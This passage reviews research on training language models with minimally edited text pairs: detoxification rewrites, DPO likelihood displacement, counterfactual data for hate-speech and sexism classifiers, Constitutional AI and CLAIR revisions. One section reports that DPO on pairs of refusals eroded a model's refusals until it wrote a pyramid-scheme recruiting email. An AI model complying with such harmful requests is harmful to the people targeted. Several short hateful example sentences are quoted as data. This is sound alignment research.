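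If displacement occurs with such pairs, probability might move from the human rewrite to another polite version, which would be harmless, or to a different insult. Zhang and colleagues' DPO training on self-made rewrites roughly halved the share of toxic responses on ToxiGen, so any displacement there did not reverse the intended effect.

### Training on two refusals

Displacement reversed the intended effect when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the researchers treated refusals as preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

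The models were already fairly cautious, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The fall was similar on requests not used in training. In one case, Llama was trained to prefer one of its two nearly identical refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and it then wrote the email.

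Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. The researchers then kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusting the scores so that the filter wouldn't simply select by length. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but training on larger shares again lowered the refusal rate.

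Another remedy is to add a supervised term with weight $\lambda > 0$, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, which directly rewards the model for giving the preferred answer. The term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

For Llama, ordinary DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers by 48.1. DPO with the supervised term raised it by 28.6, while DPO with filtering lowered it by 27.7. Filtering therefore reduced displacement without eliminating it, but the remaining displacement no longer moved the model towards compliance. COUNT already includes a supervised term, because it adds a contrastive term to the ordinary likelihood loss. Anchored objectives, which developers have combined with contrastive revisions of a model's answers, also control more than the margin between preferred and rejected answers.

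### Later explanations and proposed remedies

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the problem in terms of gradients. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. For a small DPO step on one pair, the preferred answer becomes less likely if

$$\langle g^+, g^- \rangle > \|g^+\|^2$$

In that case, pushing the dispreferred answer down lowers the preferred answer's probability by more than the direct push raises it. If the inequality holds with $\|g^-\|^2$ on the right instead, both answers become more likely. The paper suggests setting the two answers' relative weights by the lengths of their gradients, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. A toxic text and its rewrite share many tokens, so their gradients probably often point in similar directions.

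Pairs can also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changed the probability of other answers with a similar meaning. With many pairs, these effects can conflict, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. In a detoxification corpus, one rewriter may remove a word that another uses as a milder replacement, such as "idiots" in place of a stronger insult.

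Several newer methods change the training objective. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) nests one optimisation problem inside another to stabilise DPO, whose behaviour depends strongly on the supervised training that precedes it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure used to keep the trained model close to the reference model. The change is meant to stop the probabilities of both answers from shrinking towards zero.

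*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) is more relevant to rewritten text because it is about using pairs that are too similar for ordinary DPO. It treats such a pair as a comparison that provides local information about the underlying goal, instead of directly increasing the margin between the two answers. This could make use of pairs that a CHES filter would discard. But it wouldn't solve the identification problem, because when the cue and the harm change together, the comparison still doesn't show which of them mattered.

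### The assumptions behind the theory

Razin and colleagues' 2024 analysis treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can change independently. In a real network, all the embeddings come from the same weights, so changing the embedding of one context also changes those of others. The analysis also describes only the immediate effect of a training step. For answers of several tokens, it generally can't identify which other answers will gain probability.

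The explanation of "No" and "Never" depends on the embeddings being free to change during training. Other researchers had proposed that lowering one answer's probability mainly moves it to answers that are already likely, and that this "squeezing effect" causes displacement. Their proposal was based on a simplified setting where the hidden embedding stays fixed and each answer is a single token. Razin and colleagues proved that training on one pair in that setting can never lower the preferred answer's probability, because the upward push on that answer always compensates for the squeezing.

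The 2025 analysis of implicit reward models makes the opposite assumption and keeps the hidden embeddings fixed. Its strictest theorem also requires training answers to be one token long. Under these conditions, an implicit reward model ranks answers made of unseen tokens no better than chance. In both studies, training whole networks also produced the predicted effects, which suggests that each simplification captures part of how training works, though neither describes it completely.

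For toxic-rewritten pairs, the most important simplification is treating the embeddings as independent. What a network learns from "some idiots" can transfer to a sentence with a different insult, or to a stereotype without any insult, only because both sentences pass through the same weights. Neither the DPO formula nor the CHES score can predict how far it transfers, which depends on what the network learned before training on the pairs.

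## Classifier experiments with minimally edited pairs

Researchers have to measure how far what a model learns from one pair transfers to other texts. This is simplest with classifiers, because they give each text a label that researchers can check. The usual method is counterfactually augmented data, in which someone edits a labelled text just enough to make the opposite label correct, and a classifier trains on both versions. Features that the two versions share then appear equally often under both labels, so they no longer help the classifier choose between the labels.

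### The film review experiment

In the founding experiment, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers $0.65 to turn a positive film review into a negative one, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, some used quotation marks to hint at sarcasm, and one changed a rating from 3 out of 10 stars to 8. The training set contained 1,707 reviews and an edited version of each.

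The researchers then trained several classifiers, including BERT and a simple linear model that gives each word its own weight. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each labelled correctly.

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
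| 1,707 edited versions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Editors had no reason to change those words, so the words no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data.

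The last two rows show results for training sets of equal size. Compared with training on more original reviews, training on the pairs lowered both classifiers' accuracy by less than two points on original reviews and raised it by 9 to 33 points on edited ones. Part of that gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT could tell original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time. On text from other sources, which is a better test, the gain was smaller. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets.

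### Hate speech written to fool a classifier

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) combined edited pairs with texts written to fool a classifier. They started with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pretrained on more text, and trained it on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing data sets. Twenty trained annotators wrote the texts, and the team retrained the classifier on the results. They repeated this process for four rounds.

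From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of the other half. Annotators changed the label of each original text by making hateful texts harmless and harmless ones hateful. The edits had to be realistic and varied, change the text as little as possible, and clearly fit the new label. A second annotator checked each edit. The finished data set has 41,255 entries, including about 15,000 edits.

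The annotators' texts fooled the classifier 54.7% of the time in the first round and 27.7% in the last. Support for hateful groups or actions fooled the last classifier most often, at 49.2%, followed by subtle or implicit abuse at 44.5%. Threats fooled it only 18.3% of the time.

The classifiers also improved on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, each built around a known difficulty such as harmless words that look like slurs. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The last classifier was right on 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 48% for Perspective.

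These results don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the later classifiers were also trained on more data and harder examples. HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test either, since the annotators in the second round had worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those it tests.

### New data and "core features"

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, kept the amount of training data constant to isolate the effect of the edits. For hate speech, they replaced half of the original texts in the data from Vidgen and colleagues with edited ones. For sexism, a quarter of the training data consisted of sexist posts edited to be harmless.

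They scored the classifiers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. With edited texts in the training data, BERT's score on data from another source rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech. On test data from the same source as the training data, it fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for sexism and from 0.98 to 0.93 for hate speech. These results are consistent with the edits weakening cues that were useful only within one data set.

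Sen and colleagues looked for those cues in logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each word a weight. When trained on the original texts, it relied on words such as "football" to detect sexism and "wrong" to detect hate speech. When the training data included edited texts, more of its top-ranked words were gendered words or slurs against particular groups, which the researchers call core features.

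Core features in this sense are still lexical cues, because words were all the classifier could use. A word for women is a more general sign of sexism than "football", but most sentences about women aren't sexist. BERT can combine words in more complex ways than that classifier, but one result suggests that the edits may have made it more dependent on particular words. When the researchers replaced words in the hate speech test texts with synonyms, BERT's score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with edited training data, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 without it. For sexism, the score fell by similar amounts with and without edited training data.

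### False alarms on harmless text about a group

If a classifier treats group names as evidence of hate, it should wrongly flag harmless posts that mention those groups. A year later, the same research group tested this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), comparing BERT classifiers on real posts containing gender or identity words and on HateCheck.

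| Test | Harmless texts flagged, originals only | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Harmful texts missed, originals only | Harmful texts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In three of the four tests, classifiers trained on edits caught more harmful text but also raised more false alarms. They got better at distinguishing harmful from harmless text, rather than just flagging more of everything. On real posts, the sexism classifier trained with edits caught 67% of sexist texts and flagged 37% of harmless ones, a gap of 30 points, up from 20 without the edits. The extra false alarms affect people who mention a group harmlessly, including those describing abuse they have suffered.

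The kinds of edit help to explain the pattern. According to the 2021 study, 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". The two versions differ only in whom they exclude, so the word "females" is the only evidence of sexism. In the hate speech data, 23% of edits changed an identity word, while 55% changed a word expressing emotion or judgement. That may be why the hate speech classifier improved on HateCheck, where it accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on edits to gender or identity words raised the most false alarms on HateCheck, and that training on a mixture of edit types reduced them.

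### Features that the editors leave alone

A second problem with the sentence about sport is that "should not commentate" is essential to the original's sexism but appears in both versions, so it looks irrelevant. Joshi and He (2021) showed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this can make edited data worse than having none.

They described a text by numerical features and gave it a label $y$ of 1 or −1. Suppose that a feature has an average value of $y\mu$, so that it predicts the label. An editor flips the label to $-y$ but leaves the feature alone. Over the two versions, the average product of label and feature is

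$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,y\cdot y\mu + (-y)\cdot y\mu\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu) = 0$$

In Joshi and He's linear model, a feature that the editors leave unchanged gets no weight. This is the desired result for "horror" in a film review, but a feature that does determine the label also gets no weight if the editors changed something else. Joshi and He proved that when the edits cover too little of the useful information, the model can end up further from the ideal one than if it had trained on the originals alone.

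They tested this on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The classifier trained on inserted words correctly classified 79% of new insertions, compared with 75% for a classifier trained on the same number of unedited examples. It correctly classified only 55% of edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69% for the other classifier. Accuracy on a different data set rose when the researchers mixed more types of edit without adding data.

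Edits can also create new cues. Workers who had to write a contradiction often used "no" or "not", so the classifier learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On examples designed to expose this error, accuracy was 49.6% when the classifier was trained with edited data and 57.5% when it was trained without it.

Two other studies also suggest that minimal edits provide too little variety. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited pairs were no more useful for inference than the same amount of ordinary data. They were more useful than a smaller set of originals, but this benefit was associated with a greater variety of word sequences. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues generated film reviews with larger and more varied edits, which in some tests worked better than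 minimal edits written by people.

### Removing an insult and reversing a claim

The same reasoning raises a concern about pairs of toxic and rewritten text. Both texts in a pair carry the same message, so a classifier trained on them may learn to ignore it.

| Edit | Example | What the versions share | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an insult | "this moron" becomes "this person" | The message | The insult |
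| Change the target | "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport" | The demand for exclusion | The group |
| Negate the claim | "Muslims are a threat to the UK" becomes "Muslims are not a threat to the UK" | The group and "threat" | "Not" |
| Change the attitude | A complaint about gay neighbours becomes "It's wonderful having gay people round here" | The group | Words of praise or dislike |

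Only the last three can make a harmful message harmless, so only they can train a classifier to distinguish similarly worded sentences that differ in harm. But each leaves its own cue. A classifier trained only on negations could learn that "not" makes a text harmless, and would then miss "Muslims do not belong in the UK". With a mixture of edits, no single cue works for every pair. The mixture could include removing insults, but a corpus made up entirely of such edits lacks the variety that seems to matter most.

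### Language models as editors

Expert edits are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits of sexist and hateful texts with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models. They checked 100 edits per model and task by hand and found that ChatGPT had failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. The smaller models failed more often. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which replaces one stereotype with another. The classifiers that did best on new data were trained on human edits for hate speech and on a mixture of human and machine edits for sexism.

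Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, used GPT-4o mini as the editor and added a second training objective. For each text $x$, they made one version with the same label, $x_{\text{same}}$, by masking unimportant words, and one with the opposite label, $x_{\text{flip}}$. Besides the usual classification loss, the classifier minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_{\text{same}}) - d(x, x_{\text{flip}}) + \alpha\big)$$

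where $d$ is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts. The loss reaches zero once the flipped version is further from the original than the other version by a margin of $\alpha$.

An ordinary RoBERTa classifier correctly labeled 92.7% of the original sexism test posts but only 49.2% of the edited ones. All the edited posts were harmless, so it wrongly flagged about half of them. Training on human edits raised accuracy on the edited posts to 91.8%, and the new method raised it to 88.5%. On statements from a separate collection of tweets, the ordinary classifier scored 81.0%, the one trained on human edits 83.1%, and the one trained with the new method 83.4%. The gains were about 40 points on the edited posts but only about two on the tweets, so most of what the classifiers learned was specific to the edited posts.

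Newer work on other tasks confirms that the quality of the edits matters. *iFlip* (2026) reports that language models often fail to flip a label in one attempt, and that repeated feedback makes their edits more reliable and more useful for training. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a specially trained model improved topic classifiers, while edits from simple prompting made them slightly worse. Even with better editors, results still differ between tasks, as they did in the early experiments. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that machine edits generally made topic classifiers more robust but made English inference classifiers less robust.

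### Language models as classifiers

Large language models can also classify hate speech from an instruction, without training on pairs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) concluded that such models still rely on particular words or sentence structures. Llama-3, the best model it tested, misclassified 93.75% of one type of HateCheck case.

By late 2026, group names alone seemed to cause fewer false alarms. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the Chinese model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. With the wording held fixed, the differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared, but the differences in how often models missed hate did not.

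Offensive words can still mislead these models when the context makes them harmless. Another model, MiniMax, misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In its written explanations, it identified the quotations but still counted the quoted words against the texts. The older finding therefore applies more narrowly now, since slurs and quoted abuse still cause errors but a group name alone rarely does.

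Some developers now train language-model classifiers on edited pairs from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter for requests to chatbots. For each subcategory of harmful request, the developers generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different intent. On average across seven benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers also trained the filter on other synthetic data, so these figures don't show how much the pairs contributed.

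Edits can also help after training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to change a suspected shortcut in the input, then averages the classifier's predictions over the versions. The results came close to retraining on balanced data. The method requires knowing which shortcut to change, and this is easier for a group name than for the many words that can signal abuse.

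### From classifiers to generative models

The findings about edits should largely apply to reward models, which also score finished texts, and to some extent to DPO. Varied edits should help for the same reason they help a classifier, although *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used counterfactual data to fine-tune large language models.

The benefits may be smaller for better-trained models. In Joshi and He's inference experiments, training on edited data barely changed BERT's accuracy on a new data set, from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered the better-trained RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A large language model may already detect the difference a pair is meant to teach, as Llama did with ToxiGen's statements. In that case, better classification wouldn't show that the model had become less likely to write harmful text.

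Generative training also has different requirements for the harmless text in a pair. For training a classifier, the text only has to have the right label, so "AI should not commentate on sport" is adequate. A language model trained to prefer that sentence learns to produce it, but it would be useless as an answer to a question about women commentators.

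## Training experiments with rewritten text and preference pairs

Chatbot developers began training models on revised answers in 2022, but not at first on the contrast between an answer and its revision.

### Revised answers in chatbot training

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a chatbot harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer according to a written principle and revised it. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy and revises it to advise against the intrusion. The cycle could be repeated several times, each with a principle drawn at random from a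 short list, the "constitution".

Training has two stages, and only the supervised stage uses the revisions. In that stage, a pretrained language model learns to imitate the final revised answers, and the originals are not used again. In the reinforcement learning stage, the resulting model separately writes two new answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, train a reward model, which guides further training of the chatbot.

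The wifi revision is very different from a ParaDetox rewrite because it reverses the advice, and the original answer contains no offensive word to remove. Training data of this kind can include harmful text without words that mark it as harmful, though much of the harm is help with wrongdoing, which isn't toxicity.

Bai and colleagues had crowd workers compare the models' answers in open-ended conversations. People can recognise a harmful answer that contains no offensive words, so this is a better test than a toxicity score. The workers were also told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which made it harder for a model to win by refusing everything. But the overall scores combine many kinds of conversation, and they don't show how the models handled harm that isn't marked by offensive words.

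*Aligner* (2024) also used the original answers, training a separate model to correct them. The task resembles text detoxification, with the original answer as the input and the corrected answer as the target.

### Revisions as preference pairs

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned an answer and its revision into a preference pair. They argue that two separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and that a model can learn any of these differences during training. A light revision should introduce fewer such differences.

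In the CLAIR method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo improves the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement with as few changes as possible. In one example, the original answer counts two Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the number to three. The revision also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even this pair differs in ways other than correctness.

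The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens in both answers, divided by the number in either.

| Data set | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43% |
| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers | The other Llama answer | 39% |
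| Stronger preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers by other models | The other answer | 18% |

CLAIR's revisions are minimal only compared with these alternatives. Changing "moron" to "person" in "so why would anyone believe this moron?" leaves an overlap of 75%, because the two versions share six of their eight distinct words. CLAIR pairs overlap much less than that, and only four percentage points more than two answers by the same model.

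The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on it before training. Training on CLAIR pairs with a new objective, APO-zero, raised the score by as much as 7.65 points, closing 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. The largest gain from any other data set was 4.65 points.

The strongest evidence for minimal contrast comes from the "stronger preferred" pairs. Like CLAIR's, their preferred answers came from GPT-4-turbo. Training on them with APO-zero lowered the score by at least 1.70 points, so exposure to a better model's writing can't explain CLAIR's gain.

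The figure of 7.65 comes from the best of 18 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the average gain was 2.93. On a later version of the test, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points and the on-policy judge's was 5.35, so most of CLAIR's advantage over ordinary comparisons disappeared. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured general quality, not toxicity. Their results support keeping irrelevant differences out of pairs, but they don't show whether a model would learn to recognize harm or lexical cues from the differences that remain.

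### Similarity and the choice of objective

The case for minimal contrast seems to conflict with the warning that similar answers cause likelihood displacement. With DPO, the CLAIR pairs did do badly on the original test, where the best checkpoint gained only 0.55 points and the average checkpoint lost 1.68. On held-out pairs, DPO's rewards were at first as high as APO-zero's, then fell towards those of an objective designed to make both answers less likely. But DPO's rewards fell this way on all four data sets, including the two with little token overlap, so similar wording can't be the whole explanation.

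Textual similarity differs from similarity of hidden embeddings because token overlap ignores word order, while a hidden embedding depends on all the preceding text. Two answers made of the same words in a different order overlap by 100%, yet their embeddings can differ from the second word onwards. Two refusals can also share few words and still have similar embeddings. When two answers begin identically, their embeddings are equal up to the first difference, so a toxic text and a rewrite that changes only its last word are similar in both wording and embeddings.

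Razin and colleagues found that embedding similarity predicted displacement, but the number of edits did not. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured only textual similarity, so it is unclear whether Razin and colleagues would filter out CLAIR pairs.

The choice of objective can reduce the conflict. APO-zero uses the same rewards $\hat r$ as DPO, but treats the two answers separately:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

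Suppose training could give the preferred and dispreferred answers rewards of 1 and 0, or of −2 and −3. The rewards differ by 1 in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same, 0.313. The APO-zero loss is −0.231 in the first case and −0.072 in the second, so it favours the first, in which the preferred answer has become more likely.

Making the preferred answer more likely helps only if that answer is better than what the model already writes. For the opposite situation, the researchers designed APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers but lowers that of the dispreferred one more:

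$$L_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big)$$

It worked best on the off-policy pairs, where about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama. On CLAIR pairs, it made the model worse.

A developer may also not want a modern chatbot to write more like the rewrites in toxic-rewritten pairs, since many of those in ParaDetox are hastily edited internet comments. APO-down might therefore suit these pairs better than APO-zero, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't try either on toxicity. The advantage of anchoring also varied. On the later version of MixEval-Hard, DPO's best result with CLAIR was only 0.9 points behind APO-zero's.

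Before training, Llama gave its own answers a much higher probability than the revisions. Training on CLAIR pairs narrowed this gap, but the original answers remained more likely. A model could likewise learn to prefer polite rewrites by DPO's measure and still be more likely to write the original insult.

No choice among these objectives can settle whether a model learns harm or lexical cues if both change together in every pair.

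### English pairs and toxicity in other languages

Training on English toxicity pairs also reduces toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six models, using the pairs that Lee and colleagues made by steering GPT-2. They tested the models in 17 languages on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic continuations. Professionals translated some prompts from English, and others were specific to one language's culture. Perspective scored 25 continuations of each prompt. The table gives averages over the 17 languages.

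| Model | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Average toxicity before | Average toxicity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

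The two smallest models improved most, probably because Li and colleagues trained all of those models' parameters. For the larger models, they instead trained small add-on modules with less than 2% as many parameters as the full model. The smaller BLOOM model also remained more toxic when they trained it with add-on modules than when they trained all of its parameters.

Li and colleagues report that toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. They plot the individual values but do not list them. The reduction tended to be larger in languages whose sentences mGPT represented more like their English translations, with a correlation of 0.73.

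The models may have learned a rule about insults in general and applied it to every language in which they recognise one, since they can't have achieved this by memorising English insults. The researchers' examination of mGPT partly supports this explanation. They found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active during toxic continuations and became less active after DPO. Turning these neurons down by hand lowered average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032.

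Some of the 36 neurons promote related words in several languages. A few promote sexual vocabulary, and one promotes mainly words for women and girls, in languages including Spanish, German, Russian and Swedish. Such a neuron may contribute to sexist text, but it represents a topic and would presumably also be useful in an article about women's football.

The continuations are mixed. Given a prompt that threatens to kill gay people, mGPT continued the English version with more threats before training and with something like a press report afterwards. The trained model continued the Chinese version with "then I will judge you all" (in translation) and then added that their actions were not wrong, which contains no insult but is still faintly menacing.

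The evaluation could not distinguish harm from lexical cues. Perspective is weak on implicit hate, and the study does not report separate results for the roughly 40% of prompts that contain toxic words. Using Perspective also limited the study to languages it supports, which excludes many with little training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity remained.

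### Pairs made from a model's own output

Zhang and colleagues' method, Self-Reflective Detoxification, applies DPO to original sentences and their rewrites. This tests toxic-rewritten pairs more directly than the work of Lee and colleagues, whose pairs contain separate continuations. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models on ParaDetox and DetoxLLM pairs. They then used Perspective to measure the share of toxic responses to 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen.

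| Model | Before training | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | Self-made pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

Self-made pairs gave the best result for every model, possibly because their toxic and rewritten versions differ in more varied ways than those in ParaDetox. The rewriting instructions were to avoid stereotypes and focus on "growth and potential rather than criticism". One worked example turns a complaint that students are lazy into the claim that they "may benefit from additional motivation and support", which removes the accusation as well as the insulting word. Across 6,000 pairs from each source, the average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.79 for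 the self-made pairs and 0.93 for ParaDetox.

Rewrites that change a harmful claim can teach a model to avoid such claims, which faithful rewrites often can't. But they also share a recognisable tone. If every preferred text emphasises potential and support, a model can identify the preferred text in each pair by its optimism, and will be rewarded for optimism whether or not the original text was harmful.

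The word lists that trigger rewriting include ordinary words as well as insults. The five most frequent entries for Llama-3.1 were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible", while Qwen's top five included "not". The models had flagged phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized", and the procedure recorded each word separately. Because "not" is so common, it can trigger checks of many sentences that contain no insult. Longer lists generally produced more pairs and better detoxification, but they also took more computing time, so the researchers settled on 50 words.

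The comparison with ParaDetox isn't entirely fair, because the test prompts and the prompts for the self-made pairs both came from ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues also used different training settings for the two datasets. For Llama-3.1, for instance, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times as high for the self-made pairs as for ParaDetox.

A test on ParaDetox sentences suggests that the match between training and test prompts mattered. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on self-made pairs from ToxiGen cut its rate of toxic responses to these sentences from 9.16% to 7.30%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with about three quarters on ToxiGen. Training on new pairs made from ParaDetox prompts lowered the rate to 6.38%, slightly below the 6.63% for COUNT.

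All these figures come from Perspective, which can miss implicitly toxic responses. As a test that doesn't depend on Perspective, Zhang and colleagues also had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct classify 10,000 human-labelled tweets from the Implicit Hate collection. After training on self-made pairs, the model's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%. Its AUC, which measures how well it separates hateful from harmless tweets (0.5 is chance), rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

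This is the best evidence in the study that training helped the models recognise harm without lexical cues, but the improvement is small by the second measure. If one class is much more common than the other, accuracy can rise a lot just because a model becomes more or less cautious. The test also measures classification, and these models could already recognise much of the toxicity they wrote.

### Training on the rewrites alone

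*Detoxification for LLM* discards the toxic half of each pair before the final training. Its method, HSPD, starts with the hate speech collection by Vidgen and colleagues and asks a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite each text. A smaller Qwen model, trained on the toxic originals, helps to steer the wording. At each step, the procedure compares the two models' predictions for the next token and picks out tokens that the toxic model favours more. It lowers the score $s_i$ of each of these tokens:

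$$s_i' = s_i^{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\big|s_i^{\text{toxic}}\big|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. If they agree, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and almost nothing changes. As they diverge, the procedure penalises more tokens, and each one more heavily. The procedure generates 18 candidates per text and keeps the one with the highest average of Detoxify non-toxicity score and similarity to the original.

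The researchers continued training finished models, such as GPT2-XL, on 640 rewritten texts. The aim is to clean a corpus before a model first learns from it, but these models had already learned from uncleaned web text, so the results don't show what would happen if developers cleaned the whole corpus first.

For the test, each model continued ToxiGen statements 25 times, and Detoxify scored the continuations. The rewritten texts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, so statements about physical and mental disability served as an unseen category. For comparison, the researchers included the method from *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025), which uses no pairs. It generates text from tokens to which an ordinary model assigns high probability and a toxic model assigns low probability, and then trains on that text.

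| Training text for GPT2-XL | Toxicity probability, seen categories | Toxicity probability, unseen category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UniDetox's synthetic text | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Rewrites from a prompt alone | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Rewrites with token penalties | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Rewrites from the full HSPD method | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The widely quoted fall from 0.42 to 0.18 compares HSPD with the best rival methods. HSPD lowered the untreated model's score from 0.54 to 0.18, and from 0.40 to 0.19 in the unseen category. It did not always beat UniDetox, which uses text generated without pairs. With OPT-6.7B, another open model, UniDetox scored 0.18 in the unseen category and HSPD scored 0.19.

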